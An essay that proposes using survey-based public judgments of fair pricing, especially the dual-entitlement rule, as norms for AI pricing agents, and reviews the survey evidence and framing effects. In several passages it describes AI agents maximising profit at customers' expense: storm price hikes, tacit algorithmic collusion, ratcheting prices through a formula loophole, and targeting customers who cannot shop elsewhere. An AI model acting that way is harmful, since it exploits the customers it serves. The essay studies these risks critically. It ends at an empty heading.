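# Using Public Judgments of Fair Pricing as Norms for Commercial AI Agents

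## What the proposal is and why it arises

A commercial agent is an AI system that sets prices, sells, buys or bargains on a firm's behalf with little human review of each decision. Suppose one sets prices for a hardware store, and its only instruction is to maximise profit. Forecasters expect heavy snow on Thursday, and the store has 40 snow shovels, which cost it $12 each and normally sell for $20. No delivery will arrive before the storm. The agent estimates that 120 people will want a shovel at $20 and that 40 of them would still buy at $32. Selling all 40 would make a profit of 40 × $8 = $320 at the usual price and 40 × $20 = $800 at $32, so the agent raises the price to $32 by Wednesday morning.

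A human manager might have made the same calculation and still not raised the price. The customers are neighbours who will shop there again, and most shopkeepers have some idea, seldom written down, of how not to treat customers in a snowstorm. Firms have been able to rely on that idea without stating it, but once software sets the prices, somebody has to put it into words.

Since the 1980s, researchers have described business practices to ordinary people, such as how a hardware store prices snow shovels, and asked whether the firm acted fairly. The proposal is to use their answers as norms for commercial AI agents. Where the law and the firm's instructions leave a decision open, these public judgments would determine how the agent may treat customers and trading partners.

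### How far firms already delegate prices

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Bank of England asked more than 1,600 British firms how they set prices. Lombardelli and Patel (2026), in *This time it's personal*, report that 21% used what the survey called market-responsive pricing, in which algorithms, including AI, adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors. Firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. Some theme parks, for instance, have replaced fixed weekday and weekend prices with prices that change with the number of tickets already sold. The 21% surely overstates the use of commercial agents, since it includes simple algorithms as well as systems with real discretion.

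Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is at the far end of the range. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, signed a three-year lease for the shop and handed the lease to an agent called Luna. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Fortune (2026) describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. But a reporter for the news site SFGate, whose account appears in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited five months after the first reports and found that people still rubber-stamped Luna's decisions. By then, the reporter wrote, $40,000 of the original $100,000 was gone. The two descriptions of who makes the decisions differ less than they seem to, because someone who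 rubber-stamps a price list may not have considered any price on it.

It is unclear whether such systems raise prices overall. In *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026) compare two studies. Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised petrol retailers' margins by 15%, while Brown and MacKay found that drug retailers charged less when algorithms responded quickly to rivals' prices. Savagar and colleagues are more confident that prices will follow shocks faster, which is the change that matters for the hardware store. A manager may not bother to replace the paper labels on shovels for a two-day storm, but repricing with electronic labels takes almost no effort, so the question of whether to do it comes up with every forecast.

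### What the law and the firm leave open

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, which here is the store. The customer's interests enter the agent's calculation only so far as they affect sales. Online, it can be hard to tell whose agent one is dealing with. In *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, LaMontagne takes from the paper *The Coasean Singularity?* the image of a "bowling-shoe" agent, which shoppers borrow from the retailer or platform that built it. The owner therefore has reason to design it in the seller's favour. The alternative is an agent that shoppers bring and configure themselves. LaMontagne adds that there is no international agreement on whether the model's developer, the firm that deployed it or the user who approved the purchase is responsible for an agent's bad decision.

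The law sets outer limits on pricing. In most market economies, a shop may not fix prices with its rivals, mislead customers about what they will pay, or charge more on grounds such as race. Many American states also forbid price gouging, or raising prices sharply in an emergency or shortage by more than costs have risen. But those statutes generally apply only once officials have declared an emergency, and often only to necessities, so a forecast of snow will seldom trigger them. When they don't apply, the store may charge $20, $32 or $50. Legislators leave this room on purpose, because they mostly trust competition to restrain sellers and could not write a rule for every shortage of every good.

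The firm could fill this gap with its own instructions, but the few that are public suggest it may not think to. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company had one of its Claude models run a small snack shop in its San Francisco office. The prompt included the line "Your task is to generate profits from it" and warned that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In an experiment selling snacks, such a bare instruction did little harm.

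Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, think that larger firms make the same omission. They describe a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day and raised margins by 8% in three weeks. Three months later, sales were down 40%. They do not name the platform or show that its prices caused the fall, and one of the three earns a living advising companies on pricing, so the story is only an illustration. Their diagnosis is still plausible, which is that such firms fail to limit what the agent may do to customers through oversight rather than by choice.

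Before a firm delegates a pricing decision, Candelon and colleagues would have it ask whether the decision is quickly reversible without setting a bad precedent, whether it is routine, whether explicit internal rules cover it, and whether the firm could repair a mistake without a public crisis. If any answer is no, a person should stay involved. The shovel decision fails this test because the store has no rule about storms, so it goes back to the manager, who now knows that it is delicate but has learned nothing about whether $32 is too much. In the longer run, Candelon and colleagues want each firm to write a "pricing constitution" that settles what data an agent may use, how far prices may vary between groups of customers, and when a human must approve a change. These are the right topics, and the survey evidence might help firms decide what to write about them.

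### Why "be fair" is too vague

A value specification is a statement of what an AI system should aim for or avoid, in a form that developers can train a model on, enforce or test. Training requires examples of good and bad conduct that different people would label the same way. Enforcement requires a check that can stop a forbidden action before it happens, and testing requires cases with known correct answers.

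Profit easily meets all of these demands. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a language model competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers. In each round, the model chooses a product and a price for each customer. Every customer has a hidden value for every version of the product and takes the offer that leaves the largest gap between value and price. The experimenters know those values, so they can calculate the most the model could have earned in each round and split its shortfall into two errors: losing a sale it could profitably have won, and making a sale for less than the customer would have paid it, which they call "underprice regret". Across eleven models, total profit and margin per sale had a correlation of 0.99. Letting one model, GPT-5.4, reason at length before acting raised its profit from $266 to $1,936.

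This specification is exact, and under it, selling a shovel for $20 on the eve of a storm is a mistake. The simulated customers don't remember what they paid last week, wonder why the price went up, or resent it, so nothing in that market corresponds to unfair treatment. If developers tune an agent on such a measure, it will get better at finding the $32 price. Lombardelli and Patel note that in some experiments pricing algorithms have gone further and ended up colluding tacitly.

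If the instruction also says "and be fair", developers can interpret it differently. One thinks the price should stay at $20 because the store's costs have not changed. Another thinks any price is fair if the buyer knows it and accepts it freely. A third would allow $32 as long as everyone pays it, and a fourth would reserve some shovels for people who cannot get to another shop. All four are using the word correctly, but if they label training examples, their labels will conflict, and if they write a test, they will disagree on the answers.

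Current models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and one told to be fair might well hold the price, or cap the rise at a few dollars, and give a sensible reason. It may even do better than a crude rule would. But the firm could not predict which it would do or call either choice an error afterwards, and the next version of the model might choose differently under the same instruction.

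### Which fairness is meant

Two large bodies of research use the word "fairness" in other senses. In machine learning, it usually means that an algorithm treats groups equally. A lending model would fail this standard if, for example, it wrongly turned down women more often than men. The store could satisfy any such standard by charging everyone $32. Concern about equal treatment overlaps with concern about fair prices in personalised pricing, which means charging individuals different prices based on data about them, because those data can indicate race or age. But the two complaints are still separate, since a customer may object to a price based on her browsing history even if the system treats men and women exactly alike.

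Experimental economists often study how people divide a fixed sum. One player proposes a split of $10, the other accepts or refuses, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A sale can be described in the same way. If a buyer would pay up to $40 for a shovel that cost the store $12, there is $28 to share, and a price of $26 gives each side $14. But this even split is the same regardless of what the store charged last week or why it changed the price. The store also doesn't know the buyer's $40 limit, and neither do the other people in the queue. Respondents to the pricing surveys instead judge a seller's conduct in a market, and they are told the previous price and what happened to change it. The proposal uses fairness in this sense, which concerns whether a firm may raise its price and on what grounds.

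### The proposal and the conditions it must meet

The proposal starts from fairness judgments. Respondents read a vignette, a short hypothetical case such as a store raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, and rate the business's action as fair, acceptable or unfair. By changing one detail at a time, such as the reason for a price rise, researchers can see which details affect the ratings and look for a rule that predicts them. Developers would then build that rule into the agent's instructions, its training or a separate check on its actions.

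In its simplest form, the proposal limits the agent's pursuit of profit. Let π(a) be the profit the agent expects from an action a, and u(a) the share of the public that would call the action unfair. The agent chooses the action with the highest π(a) among those for which u(a) is no greater than a threshold τ, and it refers doubtful cases to a person. The store still tries to make money on its shovels, but it has fewer permitted prices to choose from. Surveys can be used to estimate u but not to set τ, so somebody has to decide and defend whether half the public should be able to rule out a price, or a tenth.

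A firm might reply that it needs no such limit, because an agent that maximised profit over years instead of days would avoid angering customers anyway. The reply has some merit, since Lombardelli and Patel suggest that worries about reputation may hold back the new kinds of pricing in Britain more than technology does. But the agent would then need a forecast of what angers people, and the surveys are an obvious source. Fairness judgments used as a forecast matter only where customers find out what happened and can take their business elsewhere, while a norm would also bind the agent when they never find out. Because the proposal is for a norm, it has more to establish, and at least six things have to be true.

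1. The surveys measure what people really think of the conduct. Otherwise the agent would be following an accident of the questionnaire.
2. The separate verdicts add up to a general rule. If they do not, developers have a collection of opinions about particular shops, and the agent has no guidance in a case that nobody has asked about.
3. The rule is reasonably stable from one country, group and decade to another. An agent with an unstable rule would hold some customers to the standards of others, or to those of their parents.
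4. Firms and agents cannot easily manipulate the judgments. Where they can, the cheapest way to comply is to tell a better story about the same price.
5. Developers can encode the rule faithfully. When the encoding fails, the agent obeys something that merely resembles what the public said, and the difference may show only in unusual cases, which are the ones that matter.
6. Public judgment has the authority to bind an agent. Without it, the surveys are sound information about opinion that a firm is free to ignore.

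If each of the six conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because most of the conditions can fail partially. A rule that holds in only one country can still govern shops there, and one that covers price rises but not haggling can still govern price rises. Meeting one condition can also make another easier to meet, since a simple rule is easier to encode. The exception is authority, which no further surveying could establish, because even a unanimous public might be wrong to object to a higher price for shovels. The higher price leaves some shovels for people who would pay a great deal for one, while the lower price lets the first forty customers buy them all.

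## The original surveys and the rule they yielded

The snow shovel case comes from a telephone survey in Canada. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) described a hardware store that raised the price of its shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard the case, 82% called the increase unfair.

Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist and his two co-authors were economists. They wanted to solve a puzzle from economics. In textbook theory, sellers raise prices whenever a good runs short, yet sports teams, car makers and ski resorts often leave the price alone and let a queue form. Kahneman and his co-authors suspected that firms hold back partly because customers would think the rise unfair, so they needed to know what customers consider unfair. They looked for general rules, which they offered only as a description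 of opinion, without claiming any moral authority for them.

### How the surveys worked

Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver, half of them women, and spoke to each for about ten minutes. Each person heard at most five questions about fairness. The questions described a merchant, landlord or employer who changed a price, rent or wage, and the respondent rated the action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The percentages below combine the first two answers into "acceptable" and the last two into "unfair".

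Most questions went to between 100 and 200 people. With 107 respondents, the margin of error on 82% is about 7 points either way, so the majority is clear. With 100 respondents split evenly, the margin is about 10 points, so a result of 53% could easily have come from a public that leans slightly the other way.

The interviewers never gave the same person two versions of a case that differed in one detail. A companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), explains why by comparing two prizes, a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus one dollar. People who each rated only one prize would rate them the same, but anyone offered the choice would take the extra dollar. Similarly, a respondent who hears two versions of a pricing case notices the detail that differs and may give it more weight than they otherwise would. Kahneman and colleagues therefore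 call a rule strong if it appears in the answers of people who each heard a single version, and weak if it appears only when people compare versions.

For a pricing agent, the strong rules are the better guide to how customers will react, because a shopper usually sees one price and at most one reason for it. The people who write the agent's policy, by contrast, compare cases side by side, so they will be tempted to add distinctions that few shoppers would draw.

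### The reference transaction

People mostly judge a new deal by comparing it with an earlier one. The clearest evidence is a pair of questions about wages. A small photocopying shop has one employee, who has worked there for six months at $9 an hour. Business is satisfactory, but a factory nearby has closed, and other shops now hire reliable workers for similar jobs at $7. In one version, the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, and 83% of 98 respondents called this unfair. In the other, the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement $7, which 73% of 125 respondents found acceptable. The job, the new wage and the local labour market are the same in both versions, but only the original employee had been earning $9.

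The objection to the pay cut was strong as well as common, since 49% of respondents chose the harshest of the four ratings.

Kahneman and colleagues call the earlier or usual deal the reference transaction. It consists of a price (or wage, or rent) and the profit the firm made at that price. If the two sides have dealt with each other before, the reference is normally their most recent price, unless the firm had said it was temporary. For a newcomer, people use the going market rate, which was $7 for the replacement at the photocopying shop. An earlier price also serves as a reference only for the same kind of deal. When a house painter moved into landscaping, where wages were lower, and cut his assistants' pay from $9 to $7, 63% of 94 respondents accepted the cut, although the assistants lost as much as the photocopying employee.

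An agent that applied this idea would need to know what this customer paid last time and what other shops charge. Kahneman and colleagues expected most disputes about fairness to arise when these point to different prices. They report, for instance, that people object less to a price rise without a cost increase behind it when competitors have raised their prices first. This is a modest concession among human shopkeepers, but it could become a loophole for pricing agents that constantly monitor one another's prices, since each agent's rise would give the others a new reference price. Wording can also change the reference price, as when a car dealer withdraws a discount instead of charging more than the list price.

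### Dual entitlement

Most of the findings fit a principle that Kahneman and colleagues named dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the reference price, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit. The firm may not increase its profit by arbitrarily charging customers more than the reference price. But if something threatens its profit, the firm may set new terms to protect it, even though customers bear the loss.

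This is more favorable to firms than one might expect, given that the public includes far more customers than shopkeepers. In one vignette, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce, and a grocer who has to pay 30 cents a head more than usual raises his price by the same amount. Of 101 respondents, 79% found this acceptable. In another, a landlord whose costs have gone up raises the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, who will have to move out. Even so, 75% of 151 respondents accepted the increase, and 39% called it completely fair. Respondents had read that other small houses were available to rent, so it is unclear how many would have accepted the increase if the tenant had had nowhere to go.

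The principle can be turned into a formula for the highest fair price. Let p₀ be the reference price, c₀ what a unit cost the firm at the time, and c₁ what it costs now. The reference profit per unit is p₀ − c₀. If the cost rises, the firm may restore that profit by charging a price p for which p − c₁ = p₀ − c₀, which gives p = p₀ + (c₁ − c₀). If the cost stays the same or falls, the firm already earns at least its reference profit at the old price. It then has no ground for a rise, and the limit stays at p₀. Both cases together give

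highest fair price = p₀ + max(0, c₁ − c₀).

The main rival is the cost-plus rule, under which a fair price is always cost plus a normal profit. The highest fair price is then the old price plus the change in cost, p₀ + (c₁ − c₀), whether costs rise or fall.

The hardware store in the opening example pays $12 for a shovel and sells it for $20. The forecast of snow doesn't change its costs, so both rules set the limit at $20, and the agent's price of $32 exceeds it by $12. If the store paid a courier $3 a shovel to bring more through the storm, it could charge $23 for those. Many shops instead set prices by a percentage markup, and one that kept the same percentage would charge $25. The lettuce question doesn't support the extra $2, because the grocer there raised his price by exactly his added cost.

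The table applies both rules to the original vignettes.

| Case | Old price | Change in unit cost | New price | Limit under dual entitlement | Limit under cost-plus | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow shovels | $15 | none | $20 | $15 | $15 | 18% |
| Lettuce | p₀ | +$0.30 | p₀ + $0.30 | p₀ + $0.30 | p₀ + $0.30 | 79% |
| Tables, half the saving passed on | $200 | −$40 | $180 | $200 | $160 | 79% |
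| Tables, whole saving kept | $200 | −$20 | $200 | $200 | $180 | 53% |

Respondents accepted only certain costs as grounds for a higher price. In one question, a grocer with several months' supply of peanut butter hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars in stock. Of 147 people, 79% called this unfair. To an economist, the grocer's cost is whatever he must pay to replace a jar, but respondents counted what he had paid for it. So c₁ has to be what the store paid for the specific item it is selling, and an agent needs to know which delivery that item came from. The cost must also belong to the transaction in question. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent because he had lost some other income, but 62% accepted a landlord charging more in one of two otherwise identical buildings because its foundation had cost more.

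People object to raising prices in a shortage even when there is no emergency. In one survey question, a town had run out of Red Delicious apples but had plenty of other apples, and a grocer who received a shipment at the regular cost raised the price by 25%. Of 102 respondents, 63% called this unfair. Most respondents also objected to a popular restaurant adding $5 for Saturday night reservations. Hardship probably strengthens the objection, since more people condemned raising the price of shovels than raising the price of apples. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) cites a comparison by Maxwell with a similar result. Among 72 students in Florida, 86% found a price rise unfair when hardship had driven up demand, compared with 69% when demand had risen for ordinary reasons.

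Other researchers soon found the same difference between price rises that were justified by higher costs and those that were not. Urbany, Madden and Dickson (1989), in *All's not fair in pricing*, asked consumers about a new 25-cent fee at cash machines. According to Eyster and colleagues, 58% thought the fee fair when higher costs justified it and 29% when they did not, though the survey had only 40 respondents.

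*Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2024) found a narrower gap in a much larger survey during the pandemic. In late 2020, 904 Americans used the same four ratings to judge price rises of around 30% on goods such as face masks, toilet paper and chicken. When the stated reason was a supply shortage, 46% found the rise unacceptable, against 56% when it was higher demand. The order fits dual entitlement, but the 10-point difference is small beside the 61 points between shovels and lettuce, and 46% is a lot of opposition to something the rule allows. The wording may explain part of this. The lettuce question stated that the grocer had paid more and by how much, whereas a "supply shortage" could mean higher costs or just emptier shelves, and the apple question shows that people disapprove of a seller who profits from empty shelves. When no reason was given, 57% objected,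 about as many as for higher demand, so customers apparently don't assume that an unexplained rise reflects higher costs.

### When costs fall

The two rules disagree only about falling costs. Cost-plus requires the firm to pass on the whole saving, while dual entitlement lets the firm keep it, because customers who still pay the old price have lost nothing. Kahneman and colleagues tested this before they ran the main surveys, and they had expected respondents to favor cost-plus.

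Survey respondents in Toronto considered a seller of tables priced at $150 whose costs had dropped by $20 a table. They said whether fairness required a new price and, if so, what it should be. The 975 responses covered four kinds of seller (a factory, a wholesaler, a furniture store and a carpenter working alone) and two sources of the saving (cheaper materials and a more efficient method). Across these versions, 13% to 40% of respondents named the cost-plus price of $130 or less, while 35% to 63% said fairness required no change. The average fair price was between $140 and $146 in every version.

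Neither rule predicts that average, since dual entitlement gives $150 and cost-plus gives $130. For the factory with cheaper materials, 48% would have left the price at $150, 20% wanted $130 or less, and the mean was $142.97. If everyone in the 20% said $130, the remaining 32% must have named about $140 on average, which divides the saving equally between the factory and its customers. The average therefore seems to combine the answers of people who followed dual entitlement, a smaller number who followed cost-plus, and a third group who thought the firm should share the saving.

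The main surveys support this reading. In one question, the cost of making a $200 table falls by $40 and the factory cuts its price by $20. In another, the cost falls by $20 and the price stays the same. The factory gains $20 a table in both, but 79% of respondents accepted the first action and only 53% the second. Strict cost-plus prohibits both, so the 79% is strong evidence against it. Dual entitlement permits both but doesn't explain the 26-point gap, which must reflect some approval of sharing. If developers allow any action that fewer than half the public call unfair, the factory may keep its whole saving, but not if they set the threshold at a third.

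Two later studies support cost-plus less than they first appear to. Eyster and colleagues, whose own theory assumes that customers resent high markups, present them as showing that people expect prices to fall when costs do. In one of them, *Fair and Square*, Konow (2001) gave American respondents almost the same case, in which a factory that sells a table for $150 finds a supplier charging $20 less for the materials. They put the fair price at $138, which passes on $12 of the saving, while the Toronto respondents had put it at $143, which passes on about $7. Both groups were therefore somewhere between the two rules. The results seem further apart than they are because Konow reports a price, while the earlier paper stresses how many people would let the firm keep the whole saving.

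The other study, by Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany (1991), is harder to reconcile with dual entitlement. They told 189 American business students about a department store that buys a rug for $100 and sells it for $200. A change in the exchange rate raises the store's cost to $120, and the store raises its price to $220. Then the exchange rate moves back, and the cost returns to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair), the students rated the store +2.3 if it went back to $200 and −0.4 if it stayed at $220.

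A score of −0.4 is only slightly on the unfair side, and the students judged a rise and a fall in cost together. Kahneman and colleagues had allowed that people might apply cost-plus under that condition, which would make it a weak rule in their sense. The price limit also depends on which deal is the reference. If it is the latest one, with a price of $220 and a cost of $120, the formula lets the store stay at $220. If it is the original one, with a price of $200 and a cost of $100, the limit is $200 because the store's cost is back to $100. Students who thought of the original deal could have followed dual entitlement and still objected.

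This choice matters a lot for software that reprices constantly. Suppose the cost of a shovel moves back and forth between $12 and $15, and the agent treats the latest deal as the reference each time. It raises the price from $20 to $23 when the cost goes up, keeps it there when the cost comes down, and raises it to $26 at the next increase. After ten such cycles, the price would be $50 while the shovel still cost $12 or $15, and every step would have complied with the formula. Competition would probably stop this well before $50, but the rule sets no limit. The simplest repair is to keep the original price and cost as the reference, so that the agent reverses a price increase when the cost falls back. If costs fell below their original level, the firm could still keep that saving, which about half the public accepts.

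### What the formula leaves out

The most unpopular price in the surveys was a rent increase. A landlord learns, as a lease comes up for renewal, that his tenant now works nearby and will probably want to stay, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of 157 respondents, 91% called this unfair. The formula also forbids the increase, because the tenant's new job doesn't raise the landlord's costs. But the formula treats this case the same as the shovel case, whereas Kahneman and colleagues conclude that exploiting one person's special dependence is exceptionally offensive.

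Discounts show why the omission matters. If a shovel usually sells for $20, an agent could offer it for $16 to everybody except the customers it knows have no other shop within reach. Nobody pays more than the reference price, so the formula allows this. The surveys did not include this case, but the respondents, who nearly all objected to the landlord's conduct, would probably object to this too. A landlord learns this kind of thing about a tenant by chance, whereas an agent with location data and purchase histories could learn it about most of its customers. An agent would need a separate rule against using evidence that a particular person cannot go elsewhere.

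Using market power can also be unfair without any change in price. A grocery chain charges 5% more in the one town where it has no competitor, although its costs and sales there are the same as elsewhere, and 76% of 101 respondents called this unfair. The formula can handle this case only if p₀ is the price in the chain's other towns. The share who objected did not change significantly when the difference was 10% or 15%. Groups of about 100 are too small to reveal a change of less than roughly 12 points, so the size of the price difference may matter a little. Still, respondents seem to have considered mainly whether the chain had a legitimate reason to charge more. An agent that expected the public to tolerate unjustified increases as long as they were small would be assuming something the surveys did not find.

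Judgments of fairness also depend on who receives the money. In one question, a store that has been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls finds one in the storeroom a week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder. Of 101 respondents, 74% thought this unfair. When the interviewers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the figure dropped to 21%. The donation makes the winning bidder no better off, so the complaint must have been largely about the store's gain. A limit on price alone does not cover this, but the verbal principle does, because it forbids a firm to increase its *profit* at the customer's expense.

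A limit on price also does not determine who gets the goods. If the hardware store keeps its shovels at $20, three people will want each one. Kahneman and colleagues asked 191 people in Vancouver how a football team should distribute scarce tickets. Most (68%) ranked a queue as the fairest method, while 28% chose a lottery and 4% an auction, and 75% ranked the auction last. An economist concerned with efficiency would reverse that order, since an auction gives the tickets to those who will pay most and a queue wastes buyers' time. This evidence suggests that most shoppers would think the store had behaved properly if it kept the old price and sold its forty shovels to the people first in line.

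The rule doesn't apply to some goods. People admire an investor who sells shares for twice what they cost a month ago, and they don't expect the owner of a house or a painting to sell it below the market price. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the exception covers goods with an active resale market, especially those held as a store of value, because a buyer who could resell at the higher price has not really lost anything. They report no survey question that tests this, and the exception has become harder to apply. Anyone can now resell a doll or a concert ticket online within minutes, but it seems unlikely that this has made people content to see a shop auction them.

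The formula also lets a firm protect less than the principle does. Profits can fall because sales have dropped, even if the cost of a unit has not changed. In a pair of questions about wages, 77% called a 5% pay cut unfair when the company was making money, but 68% accepted it when the company was losing money. By analogy, customers might tolerate a higher price from a shop struggling to survive. None of the pricing questions tested that directly, and a firm can easily falsely claim to be struggling, so developers have good reason to leave this exception out.

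The last complication is that entitlements belong to particular customers. Many respondents who would let a landlord charge a new tenant a higher rent thought it unfair to charge a sitting tenant the same rent on renewal. Tenants could easily lose this protection, because few respondents objected if the landlord sold the house to someone who intended to raise the rent. In a shop, the same distinction would entitle a regular customer to last winter's price but a first-time visitor only to the going rate. An agent that followed it literally would be practising personalised pricing, charging two people in the same queue different prices for the same shovel because of their purchase histories.

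## How wording and the seller's identity change the answer

To apply dual entitlement, respondents need a reference price, which they have to find in the description of the case. Kahneman and colleagues tested how much the description matters with two versions of a case about a car dealer whose popular model is so scarce that customers wait two months for delivery. In one version, the dealer has been selling the car at list price and now charges $200 more. In the other, he has been selling it for $200 below list price and now charges list price. The price rises by $200 in both versions, but 71% of the 130 people who heard the first called the dealer's action unfair, compared with 42% of the 123 who heard the second.

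A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same case differently. Such effects are a serious problem for a value specification. Suppose the dealer's pricing agent may do anything that fewer than half the public would call unfair. It may then raise the price by $200 if the increase is described as the end of a discount, but not if it is described as a surcharge. The agent's records contain last week's price, this week's price and perhaps a list price, but these don't determine which description is correct, so the survey doesn't settle whether the agent may raise the price.

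Two pairs of questions about pay produced even larger gaps.

| What happens | One description | Unfair | Other description | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buyers pay $200 more | $200 above list price | 71% | $200 discount withdrawn | 42% |
| Wages buy 6% to 7% less | 7% pay cut, no inflation | 62% | 5% raise, 12% inflation | 22% |
| Workers lose about a tenth of their pay | 10% wage cut | 61% | 10% annual bonus cancelled | 20% |

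The two cases in the second row differ slightly. A 5% raise during 12% inflation reduces what workers can buy by about 6%, and the pay cut reduces it by 7%, but that one-point difference can't explain the 40-point gap. Kahneman and colleagues think people see a pay cut as a loss and a small raise as a gain, even if prices have risen faster, and object more to a firm that imposes a loss than to one that withholds a gain.

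Wording can also shift opinion without reversing it. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports a 2016 survey of 1,233 Dutch adults about web shops that charge different people different prices for the same product. More than 80% found this unacceptable. When the question instead described a discount based on a person's online behaviour, about 65% found it unacceptable, and it hardly mattered whether the respondent or somebody else would get the discount. A developer could rely on this result, because a clear majority objects under both descriptions.

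Most framing effects in moral judgment are smaller than those in the table. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive and negative wordings change moral judgments. When different people saw each wording, the average effect was 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. An effect of 0.22 would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 59% against 41%. The gaps in the table are 29 to 41 points, so either Kahneman and colleagues chose unusually powerful examples or their paired versions differ in more than wording.

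### When the description carries information

Some pairs differ in more than wording. Most objections to the doll auction disappeared when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Because that detail changes who gets the money, the two versions describe different acts, and an agent should treat them differently.

Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley found in *The Price of Fairness* that people were substantially more willing to accept a price increase if it came with an apology or a public-minded reason, such as supporting furloughed employees. A public-minded reason changes what the firm is doing if the firm really spends the money that way. But a customer who gets an apology still pays the same price to the same firm for the same purpose, so a specification should give the apology no weight.

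If respondents were judging what buyers had reason to expect, both of their verdicts in the car dealer case could be right. This defence doesn't work well for the inflation pair. A list price indicates what the car normally costs, and shoppers know that discounts end, so a buyer who misses one had less reason to count on it. Kahneman and colleagues partly agree, since they call the reference price in the discount version ambiguous. Similarly, employees often understand that a bonus depends on how business is going. But it is hard to see what employees learn from the word "raise" that would make a 6% loss of purchasing power easier to justify.

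In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 psychology students answer both versions of nine problems, then look at each pair together and say whether people should treat the two versions alike. Frisch called the result a true framing effect if most students had answered the two versions differently but thought they shouldn't have, and a pseudo framing effect if they stood by the difference.

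The clearest true effect came from a choice between two responses to an epidemic, with the results given as lives saved in one version and as deaths in the other. The students' answers differed between versions 65% of the time, but only 10% of the students thought the versions deserved different answers. A pseudo effect came from a case in which a friend offers to fetch you a beer while you lie on the beach, and the only place that sells it is either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery. The students would pay $3.80 on average for the hotel's beer and $2.90 for the grocery's, and 60% said the two cases should get different answers, although the beer and the beach were the same.

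The problem most like the car dealer's compared two petrol stations. One charged 90 cents a gallon plus 5 cents for using a credit card, and the other charged 95 cents with 5 cents off for cash. The wording made no significant difference to how the students would pay, and none of the 31 thought it should. This suggests that many people would think they should judge the dealer the same way in both versions if they saw them together. But the evidence is weak, because Frisch asked how the students would pay, not whether the stations were being fair.

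### The size of the increase

The size of the grocery chain's premium made little difference to respondents, but each had heard only one figure (5%, 10% or 15%) and had nothing to compare it with. Size does matter when people have a comparison. In Buccafusco and colleagues' study, participants tolerated moderate increases much more readily if they had first considered large ones.

This insensitivity could make an agent behave badly. Suppose 45% of respondents call a 5% premium unfair, and the figure is the same for a 15% premium. An agent that picks the most profitable action that fewer than half the public reject would charge 15%, or more if the survey had covered higher premiums. Respondents may well think 15% is worse than 5%, but nobody asked them to compare the two. A survey therefore needs some questions that show several amounts together. Their order should vary between respondents,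 because seeing a large increase first makes the others look moderate.

### Who the seller is

Opinion also depends on who profits. Jauernig, Uhl and Pies (2024), in *When Goliath sells to David*, analysed the answers of 491 people who each read one of two cases set in the coronavirus crisis. In one, a hospital desperately needs caregivers, and a new caregiver gets a wage 30% higher than is customary because of the increased demand. In the other, the hospital desperately needs face masks, and a wholesaler gets a price 30% higher than is customary because of the increased demand. Participants rated their agreement that the higher wage or price was fair, from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 5.41 for the caregiver's wage and 2.88 for the wholesaler's price, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations.

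Dual entitlement doesn't predict this gap, because neither seller's costs had gone up. Jauernig and colleagues attribute it to power. They asked half the participants whether the hospital was generally more powerful than the seller, and agreement averaged 4.99 when the seller was the caregiver and 4.13 when it was the wholesaler. Participants who thought the seller was weaker also thought the increase was fairer.

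Their own figures, however, suggest that power explains only a small part of the gap. In the caregiver case, each extra point of agreement that the hospital was more powerful was associated with a fairness rating 0.46 points higher. The two cases differed by 0.86 points in perceived power, which would account for about 0.4 points of the 2.5-point gap. The rest may reflect different attitudes to wages and prices, or to a person and a company, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Beliefs about who gains may also matter, since 49% of participants thought that only one side was better off after the mask sale, compared with 24% for the caregiver's contract.

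Lu, Bolton and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence on power in *The Price of Power*, which compares price increases by firms with more and less market power. When costs had risen, people thought an increase less fair if it came from a more powerful firm, because they believed it had more control over its prices and was exploiting its customers. A national chain that added a courier's fee to the price of its shovels would therefore probably meet more resistance than the hardware store, even though the dual-entitlement formula allows any firm to pass on its whole cost increase. Power made no difference when the increase was clearly beyond the firm's control, which people considered fair, or when the firm raised prices to exploit demand, which they considered unfair. So the objection to a $32 shovel should apply to shops of every size.

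Motive may connect these results. Campbell (1999), in *Why did you do that?*, proposes that customers sometimes judge whether a price is fair by inferring the firm's motive for it. Developers can't easily write a rule about motives, because an agent told to maximise profit has the motive customers object to, whatever price it chooses. But they can write rules about the facts customers use to infer a motive, such as whether costs have risen and who receives the extra money.

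### Human and algorithmic price-setters

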